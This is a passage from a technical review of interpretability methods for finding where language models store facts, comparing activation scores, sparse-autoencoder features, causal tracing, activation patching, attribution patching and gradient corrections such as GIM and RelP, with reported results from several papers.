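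It is also unclear whether "language" is the right description. The title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests that the writing system may matter more. Some of the original results fit this. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. When they zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

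### Can activations point to an answer?

In their paper on query-relevant neurons, Chen and colleagues argue that activation-based methods can't directly attribute a model's output to a specific input.

A neuron's activation depends only on the model's weights and the text so far. So after "The capital of Ireland is", every neuron has the same activation whether we want to explain the probability of "Dublin" or "Cork". Yet a neuron may raise one probability and lower the other. If we rank neurons using only these activations, we get the same ranking for both answers, so we can't use it to identify which neurons make each answer more likely.

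In a long answer, later activations depend on the earlier words because those words become part of the input. But the model still computes the activations at each position before it predicts the next token, so the same argument applies.

I think the argument is correct for a single input, but many activation-based methods compare activations across inputs. Tang and colleagues' method worked because French text nearly always continues in French. A neuron that is active mainly on French text is therefore also active mainly before French words, and this correlation was enough to find neurons that influence the output. The activation baselines of Dai and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues rank neurons by activation size, so their poor results aren't evidence against methods that compare inputs.

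Comparisons are harder to set up for a single fact. To find the neurons for Ireland's capital, we would need one set of prompts that lead to "Dublin" and another set that don't but are otherwise alike in every relevant way. Almost all natural prompts for "Dublin" mention Ireland, so the comparison would also pick out neurons that only respond to the country's name. And as the suppression neurons show, we couldn't tell from the comparison whether a neuron helps or hinders the answer. Tang and colleagues learned what their neurons did only by changing them.

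The main advantage of activations is that they take little compute to collect, since one forward pass gives them for every neuron. The total can still be large, because seven languages at 100 million tokens each means processing 700 million tokens. But researchers can then use the recorded activations to compare any pair of languages.

### Weighing activations by their effect on one token

A forward pass also gives us enough information to estimate how a neuron affects a particular answer. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score each FFN neuron by

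$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the answer token, $x$ is the residual stream just before the FFN adds to it, and $v$ is the neuron's output vector multiplied by its activation. The two probabilities come from multiplying $x$ and $x+v$ by the model's output matrix and applying the softmax, as if the model ended at that layer.

They use a vocabulary of four tokens to explain why the score includes $x$. If the stream gives the tokens scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises this probability to 0.20. One that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Doubling the first neuron's activation makes it add 6, 2, 2 and 2, which raises the probability to 0.64. The effect therefore depends on the activation, on how much the neuron adds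 to the scores of competing tokens, and on what is already in the stream.

The score measures the effect of adding one neuron before the others in its layer, whereas ablation measures the effect of removing it while the others remain. The two can give different results when neurons are redundant. In the earlier example of two redundant neurons, adding either one alone raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.982, so both would get high scores, even though removing only one has little effect.

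Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all with the correct token among the model's top ten predictions. For each sentence, they used each method to select ten FFN neurons, then set these neurons' parameters to zero and measured the average probability of the correct answer.

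| Neurons selected by | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability (their method) | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × rank score of the answer | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Rank score of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
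| Activation × length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The rank score is 1 divided by the answer's position in a list of the vocabulary's tokens, sorted by how strongly the neuron's output vector favours each one.

The last three methods do not use the answer, and none of them found neurons that mattered much for it. Removing the ten most active neurons increased the average probability of the correct answer, perhaps because some of them raised the probability of competing tokens. These results fit the objection to activations. The best methods differ much less from one another than from these three, so most of the improvement seems to come from using the answer at all.

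In Llama-7B, neurons selected for increasing the answer's probability were all in layers 23 to 31, but those selected for increasing its log probability appeared from layer 17 onwards. The answer's probability stays low through most of the model, so a neuron in a middle layer may multiply it several times while adding little to it.

The method only detects neurons that affect the answer directly through the output matrix. An early neuron may be essential because it activates a later one, even though its own vector may not directly increase the answer's probability. Yu and Ananiadou call the direct contributors value neurons and the ones that activate them query neurons. They find query neurons by checking how well each earlier neuron's vector matches the input weights of the value neurons. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers reduced the answer's probability by about 95% in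 both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons.

Even a neuron that contributes strongly and directly to an answer may not be specific to one fact. One value neuron in GPT2-large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and other countries, so it could score highly on many questions that have a country as their answer. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with gradients or causal tracing, so we don't know how much accuracy the method loses by ignoring the later layers.

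### Neurons or features

Some of these difficulties may come from using neurons as the unit, because no scoring method can separate unrelated facts that share a neuron. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead used the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2 models. To remove a feature, they set its activation to zero, used the autoencoder to reconstruct the model's internal vector from the remaining features, and put the result back into the model.

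They tested the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models on the same collection of facts Dai and colleagues used. Removing the most active features of the residual stream after the FFN lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. The features were also easier to interpret. Another language model's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real ones, around four times the correlation for neurons.

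The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the residual stream contains contributions from every earlier layer, while a neuron belongs to one FFN. But features of the FFN activations also did much better than neurons, with an effect only about 10% smaller than that of the residual-stream features. An autoencoder also never reconstructs a vector perfectly, so some of the drop in probability could come from reconstruction errors rather than from the missing features.

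The researchers selected features by activation alone and neurons by an integrated-gradients method. So in this experiment, the components chosen by activation had the larger effect on the answer. But the features may not be specific to that answer, since removing a very active feature might damage many others. To test specificity, the researchers varied the proportion of facts in the input that belonged to five chosen relations. When none did, the features associated with those relations were nearly inactive, while the neurons remained active. This is evidence that features distinguish groups of relations, but it doesn't show that they distinguish answers such as Dublin and Paris.

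The evidence on interpretability is also mixed, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* found only a small advantage for features. Features also take more work to use than neurons, which are already part of the model. Someone has to train an autoencoder to get features, and it's not obvious which weights to change to edit one. And a feature's activation, like a neuron's, is the same whether we want to explain the answer "Dublin" or "Cork", so finding the features behind a particular answer still requires an ablation, a gradient or some other measure of their effect.

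## How causal tracing finds the states that carry a fact

Causal tracing changes a model's internal states to see whether the answer changes, which is the most direct way to find out whether those states affect it. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies effects passing through an intermediate step.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The aspirin is then a mediator between the drug and the patient's health. Write $Y(x, z)$ for the outcome when $x$ says whether the patient takes the drug (1 or 0), and the patient takes as much aspirin as they would if the drug status were $z$. There are three effects to measure:

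$$\text{Total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$
$$\text{Direct} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$
$$\text{Indirect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but does take the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. Doctors can't observe one patient both with and without the drug, so they estimate these effects from groups of people. A language model is easier to study because researchers can run it on both versions of a prompt and set any internal value.

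In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the component the value it had when the prompt contained "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the component at its "nurse" value.

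In GPT-2 small, replacing only 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as replacing all of them. This suggested that researchers might also trace other behaviours to a small part of a model.

### The three runs of a causal trace

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted the method to facts. For "The capital of Ireland is", the procedure would go as follows:

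1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and a program records the residual-stream vector at every token and layer. These vectors are the states.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Ireland", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
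3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise, but at one token and one layer it overwrites the corrupted state with the clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "Dublin" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run. Let $P_{*,\,i,l}$ be the probability after restoring the state at token $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect of the corruption is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the state is $P_{*,\,i,l} - P_*$. Averaging over $N$ facts gives the average indirect effect:

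$$\text{AIE}(i,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P^{(n)}_{*,\,i,l} - P^{(n)}_{*}\right)$$

Prompts differ in length, so Meng and colleagues average over tokens with the same role, such as the last token of the subject.

Here is how a trace of the Ireland prompt might look in a 48-layer model, with invented probabilities:

| Run | Probability of "Dublin" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
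| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Restored at "capital", any layer | 0.10 | 0 |
| Restored at "Ireland", layer 15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Restored at "Ireland", layer 40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Restored at "is", layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Restored at "is", layer 40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The total effect is 0.50. Restoring "capital" has no effect because the noise on "Ireland" never reached it. In a GPT model, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the other rows, the information is at "Ireland" in the middle layers and has moved to "is" by layer 40. The indirect effects of 0.25 and 0.45 add up to more than the total effect because the late state at "is" already includes information from "Ireland", so indirect effects can't be treated as each state's separate share of the answer.

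### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each prompt. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two groups of states had large indirect effects. One was at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. This was expected because the model computes its prediction from the last state at that position, and restoring that state always brings back the full clean probability.

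The other group was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 15. The main text puts this peak at 8.7 points, but in the appendix, restoring the layer-15 state raised the probability to 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. By either figure, restoring one vector recovered between a third and a half of the lost probability. When the researchers picked the best layer for each fact separately, the average rose to 19.5%, so the best layer varies from fact to fact.

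A state contains everything that earlier blocks added to it, so we can't tell from these results whether attention or the FFNs produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the two kinds of block separately. Restoring a single block's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the FFN outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring ten attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

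They then restored a clean state at the last subject token while holding the FFN outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. An early state therefore seems to help only if the middle FFNs can process it, and that processing is finished by the higher layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this change. This experiment is better evidence for the role of the FFNs than the peak alone.

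From these results, they propose that the middle FFNs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any one of the middle FFNs could store a given fact equally well, and they test this by editing weights with ROME.

The traces are also compatible with a weaker account. In a name such as "Space Needle", the last token is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. The FFNs there might mainly identify what the name refers to, and other components might supply the city later. Restoring the state would help recover the correct answer in either case.

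Some individual facts also break the pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference. The average pattern was similar in other models, from a 334-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but the layers with the largest effects differed.

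### A subject, a score and a window of layers

Causal tracing corrupts part of the prompt, so we have to choose which part. The choice is easy for a fact triplet, because the subject is one of its three parts. It is less clear for a question like "Why does the Moon have phases?", where we could add noise to "the Moon", to "phases" or to both, and each choice would remove different information.

Meng and colleagues' target score is the probability of the next token, which is enough for an answer like "Seattle". For continuations of several words, such as "was caring", Vig and colleagues took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It isn't obvious that this would work for a whole paragraph.

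Causal tracing usually identifies a token position and a range of layers, not a neuron. For example, Meng and colleagues report an FFN peak at layer 17 because restoring layers 13 to 22 together had the largest effect.

Restoring several layers can give a very different result from restoring one. Suppose two FFN layers each add 6 to the input of a sigmoid that has a bias of −9. The probability of the answer is 0.953 with both layers intact and 0.0001 with both corrupted. Restoring either layer alone raises it only to 0.047, but restoring both raises it to 0.953, an increase about ten times the sum of the two separate increases.

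Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for such a difference in GPT-2 XL. They restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 FFN layers and compared the peak effects with the sums of the effects from restoring the same layers one at a time. The window effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums, and the peak with single layers was fairly weak. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone, or that restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from spreading between its layers. They recommend starting with single layers and using a window only if the single effects are small.

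Meng and colleagues also compared their traces with integrated gradients for the same hidden states. The gradient maps were scattered and didn't highlight the last subject token or the middle FFNs. But the comparison covered only a handful of facts, and for each state they plotted the length of its score vector, which hides whether individual scores were positive or negative.

### Noise or another subject

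We can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" instead of adding noise to it, so that the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption on 145 pairs of prompts from the dataset of Meng and colleagues. The FFN effects at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hardly noticeable with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

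Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information, because its training didn't include such vectors. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", and certain attention heads copy the name from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way but attended to the other name. When they added noise to it instead, attention split between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise did.

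The two corruptions also remove different information, which might explain part of the gap. Noise can hide even that the subject is a country. A restored state could then make "Dublin" more likely just by indicating that the prompt is about some country, which favours capitals in general. If we replace "Ireland" with "France", the prompt still names a country, so a state has to carry more specific information to bring "Dublin" back. Replacement is therefore a better test for a particular fact, but it requires a second subject with the same number of tokens and a known answer.

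Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they corrupted the input. They found much the same pattern when they changed the distribution of the noise or also corrupted the token after the subject. But all these variants used noise, so the checks couldn't reveal a problem with noise itself.

The choice of score matters as well. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the score of the correct token before the softmax minus the score of the wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". They added up the FFN effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject:

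| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle, using probability | Ratio of last to middle, using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When researchers corrupt the input with noise and measure the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last subject token. The importance of the last subject token therefore depends partly on measuring probabilities.

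Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the answer, because probability can't fall below zero. In the name-copying task, replacing a name left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so restoring such a component could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two attention heads of this kind when they used probability, but found both with the logit difference. The same limit applies to the facts in GPT-2 XL, where a harmful state could lower the average probability by at most 8.47 percentage points.

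### Rewording the question

If a trace located where a model stores a fact, the location should stay the same when someone rewords the question. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for inspecting and editing language models, and they used it to trace several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
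| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

These are a few selected examples without statistics, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs closer study. Other facts showed similar patterns. The peaks for different wordings tended to fall in the same region of the model, but not reliably at the same layer.

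The layer with the largest effect can be expected to shift somewhat, because most of a state carries over from one layer to the next. Restoring layer 14 may help almost as much as restoring layer 18, so a small change can decide which has the larger effect. The wording also affects what information the model has when it reaches the subject. In "The capital of Ireland is", the model has already processed "capital" when it reaches "Ireland", but in "Ireland has as its capital", it reaches "Ireland" before anything indicates which fact about Ireland it will need.

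These explanations make the variation less surprising, but they don't make it easier to identify a single layer. ROME edits one layer, and a trace of one prompt is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Benz and colleagues point out that this agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is little help in predicting where an edit will succeed.

### Components that matter only together

Testing one component at a time can miss a group of components that only have an effect together. Vig and colleagues had already found a large gap between separate and joint effects. In GPT2-xl, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 2.9, but changing them all at once had an effect of 225.2. Neurons here are the individual numbers in a state, not the FFN neurons discussed so far. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

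Their measure exaggerates the gap, because changes in a ratio multiply. If ten neurons each raise the ratio of "he" to "she" by half, their separate effects of 0.5 add up to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, even if each one adds to the model's internal scores independently of the others.

There are too many possible groups to test them all. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, therefore search for a good group with gradients. They assign each component a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute its output as

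$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would normally compute from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its value in the corrupted run. At $m_i = 0$ the component works normally, at $m_i = 1$ it takes its corrupted value, and in between it mixes the two. The program adjusts all of these numbers by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

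where $\ell(m)$ measures how much the intervention changes the model's answers. The first penalty keeps the group small. The second is zero only when every $m_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, so it pushes the program towards a clear choice for each component. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increase during the search to avoid settling on a group too early. At the end, the program selects every component whose number is above 0.5.

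This procedure puts corrupted values into a clean run, whereas Meng and colleagues put clean values into a corrupted run. The direction affects which groups of components a one-at-a-time test would miss. In the earlier example of two FFN layers that are both needed, restoring one barely raises the probability, but corrupting one lowers it from 0.953 to 0.047. For redundant components, like the neurons described earlier, restoring one raises the probability, but corrupting one barely lowers it.

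Yan and colleagues tested the search on 200 facts from the dataset of Meng and colleagues. They compared it with selecting the components that had the largest effects when tested separately, and with taking the best of 1,000 random groups. The results for GPT2-small were:

| Largest share of components replaced | Best of 1,000 random groups | Largest separate effects | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
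| 2.5% | 3.9 | 27.5 | 756 |
| 5% | 13.8 | 66.0 | 1,790 |
| 10% | 239 | 108 | 8,376 |
| 15% | 122 | 197 | 21,156 |
| Time in hours | 4.0 | 32.4 | 0.13 |

The scores are presumably ratios, since a difference in probability could never exceed 1. Their steep rise with group size is weak evidence of interactions, because ratios would multiply even if the components acted independently. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence. If every component contributed independently, choosing those with the largest separate effects should come close to the best possible group. But the joint search scored about 27 times as high as this method even for the smallest group, and at 10% the best random group also beat the components chosen separately. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best group, so stronger ones may exist.

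The method's components are the 768 numbers that each FFN outputs. These aren't FFN neurons in this report's sense, because each one combines contributions from all the neurons in that layer. The selected groups are also large, since 5% of the 9,216 components in GPT2-small is about 460. Yan and colleagues fit one set of numbers $m_i$ to all 200 facts, so the search finds components that matter for recalling facts in general. To find those behind "Dublin", they would have to run a separate search on prompts about Ireland's capital.

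## When gradient scores agree with interventions

Unlike causal tracing, gradient attribution doesn't change anything in the model. But researchers can use the derivatives it computes to predict what would happen if they changed an activation, then make the change and check.

### Attribution patching

In activation patching, a program copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Causal tracing does this with whole states, but it works for single neurons too. Let $a_{\text{clean}}$ be a neuron's activation on "The capital of Ireland is" and $a_{\text{corr}}$ its activation in a corrupted run, for example one with "France" in place of "Ireland". Write $F(a)$ for the target score when the neuron has activation $a$ and the rest of the input is the corrupted one. If the slope of $F$ stayed constant between the two activations, restoring the clean one would change the score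 by

$$F(a_{\text{clean}}) - F(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{corr}}}$$

This estimate is attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022. The method can also estimate the effect of putting the corrupted activation into the clean run, using the gradient from the clean run. This reverse version estimates how much worse the answer would get without the neuron's normal activation, rather than how much the neuron could help recover the answer in the corrupted run.

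If we use the clean run and replace the corrupted activation with zero, we get gradient times activation again, apart from the sign. The knowledge-neuron method also starts from zero, but it adds up gradients along the path from zero to the actual activation instead of using just one.

The choice of baseline changes which neurons score highly. The neuron in the first gradient example had an activation of 2.0 on the Ireland prompt and a slope of 0.1, so it scored 0.2 against a baseline of zero. If its activation falls to 0.5 when the prompt mentions France, it scores 0.15 against that run. But if it responds to the word "capital", its activation may be 2.0 in both runs, so it scores zero. The score against zero reflects the neuron's whole contribution to "Dublin", while the score against the France run reflects only the part that depends on the country.

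As in causal tracing, replacing the subject gives the more specific test, but it requires a suitable second prompt, and there may not be one for a question like "Why does the Moon have phases?" Zero can always be used, but a neuron might never take that value in normal use.

### What the estimate saves

Patching Llama-2-7B's 352,256 FFN neurons one at a time takes one run of the model per neuron for each pair of prompts. If we also patch each token position separately, a six-token prompt needs over 2.1 million runs, or almost 12 hours at 50 runs per second. Attribution patching scores every neuron at every position with two forward passes and one backward pass. The gap grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model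 Chinchilla.

They rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them in that order to measure the real effects. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one run, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never get tested, so they concentrate on underestimates.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For neurons, they used a prompt that gave Barcelona as the city and left the country blank, and took the corrupted activations from a matching prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching found the important neurons with fewer runs than any alternative, including patching random groups and averaging the results. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. These tests show that the ranking is useful, but the researchers didn't check whether the estimated effects were the right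 size.

They recommend the estimate for small components such as neurons and are less sure about using it for whole layers. Patching a layer changes much more at once, so the slope at the starting point is less likely to stay accurate over the whole change.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first occurs in attention, where a head compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at the others, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Suppose a head gives "Ireland" a weight of 0.998, and patching the query would lower that token's score by 7. If the other scores stay the same, the weight is a sigmoid function of that score and falls to 0.269. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 0.017, which is over forty times too small.

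To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes. It doesn't directly help with FFN neurons, but this matters less because they don't feed straight into a softmax.

The second problem can affect neurons. A neuron may directly raise the score of "Dublin" by 1.0 while also causing later layers to lower it by 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates that reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

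To disrupt such cancellations, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute all the scores and average their absolute values. This takes 32 more backward passes for a 32-layer model. On the Barcelona prompt, this fix greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons in the largest Pythia model. Two of the three neurons they highlight had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The fix helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, since a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*.

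### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors, mainly for attention heads. For each task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are the results for factual prompts:

| Model | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
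|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 69% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42% | 32% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | not run | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% | not run | 57% |

On the name-copying task, plain attribution patching had errors of only 15% to 22%. The way the prompts were corrupted may explain part of the difference from the factual prompts. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced the token at a fixed position with a random one, which can disturb the model more than swapping one name for another. They didn't run integrated gradients on the two largest models because scoring each head on its own path would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

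The last column adds the next term of the approximation. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, it is

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) \approx \delta F'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 F''(a)$$

The second derivative $F''$ measures how quickly the slope changes. Most of this curvature comes from the layers that process the neuron's output. The true curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than an estimate based on the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with that estimate.

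A second term that is large relative to the first can indicate that an estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

For neurons after the activation function, which this report covers, the second-order correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that these neurons' effects are nearly linear. That agrees with the results on Pythia, but a small improvement doesn't show that the original error was small. In the table, the correction also makes little difference for Gemma-2-9B, where the error is large.

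Estimates can rank heads fairly well even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the estimated and true ranks of the heads had a correlation of 0.72, despite the 52% error. But the ranking can still be badly wrong for individual heads. On the name-copying task, one head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

### When a single patch misses the effect too

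So far, we have treated activation patching results as correct. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where gradients and single patches agree but are both misleading.

Suppose a prompt mentions Ireland twice, and a head at the last token gives each mention half of its attention. If both positions hold the same information, lowering one attention score has no effect, because the softmax moves the weight to the other. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $e_j$ the score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

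$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, and the other terms are tiny because their weights $s_k$ are tiny. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though lowering the scores of those high-weight positions together would change the output. Redundant neurons cause the same problem, but here it occurs inside a single attention head.

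Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights so that positions with different information count for more in the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. It also treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, because otherwise the model seems to compensate for a missing component by amplifying the rest.

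The third change prevents double counting. If $X = 3$, $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$, then $QK$ is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all 180. But the gradient of $QK$ with respect to $X$ is 120, so gradient times input gives 360. This total counts 180 for changing $Q$ with $K$ fixed and another 180 for changing $K$ with $Q$ fixed. GIM corrects this by halving the gradient wherever two such factors are multiplied, including in a gated FFN.

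Edin and colleagues chose GIM's temperature adjustment by experiment and acknowledge that it may help for reasons other than self-repair. Zhang and Wang found GIM's scores significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But they compared the scores with the effects of patching one head at a time, while GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several components change together. A method can't match both effects when the components are redundant, so a researcher has to decide which effect to measure before comparing methods.

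### Gradient methods on a common benchmark

One way to test joint effects is to keep the highest-scoring components, replace the activations of all the others, and see how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers call the selected components and the connections between them a circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents a benchmark for finding circuits, with five models and four tasks: name copying, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Attribution methods did best, along with methods that optimize a number for each component, as Yan and colleagues' search does.

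Three later papers report leading results on this benchmark. Edin and colleagues claim the best performance for GIM, ahead of a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues find that the best attribution method is RelP, which is relevance-based. Most recently, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a method that learns its attributions ranks first on the official leaderboard. These claims were made at different times, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

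Like GIM, RelP treats normalization factors as constants and halves gradients at multiplications, but it also holds the sigmoid factor inside SiLU and the attention weights fixed. Because the attention weights are fixed, RelP ignores any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends, which Edin and colleagues consider a potentially important loss. Both methods need only one backward pass, so their results suggest that correcting the gradient can help more than taking many uncorrected gradients along a path.

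However, the benchmark provides little evidence about individual neurons, because its original circuits consist of attention heads and whole FFNs, or of the connections between them. *Matryoshka attribution* adds a version with FFN neurons.

### A few hundred neurons for a grammar rule

Arora and colleagues tested neurons directly in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The target score was the logit difference between the two verbs. They used gradients on 300 pairs of prompts to select neurons, then tested those neurons with interventions on 40 others.

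Let $m(C)$ be the average target score when the circuit $C$ works normally and every other neuron has its mean activation. Let $m(M)$ be the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with all neurons at their means. They define

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If the circuit is good, the value should then be near 0, because the rest of the model contains no backup for it.

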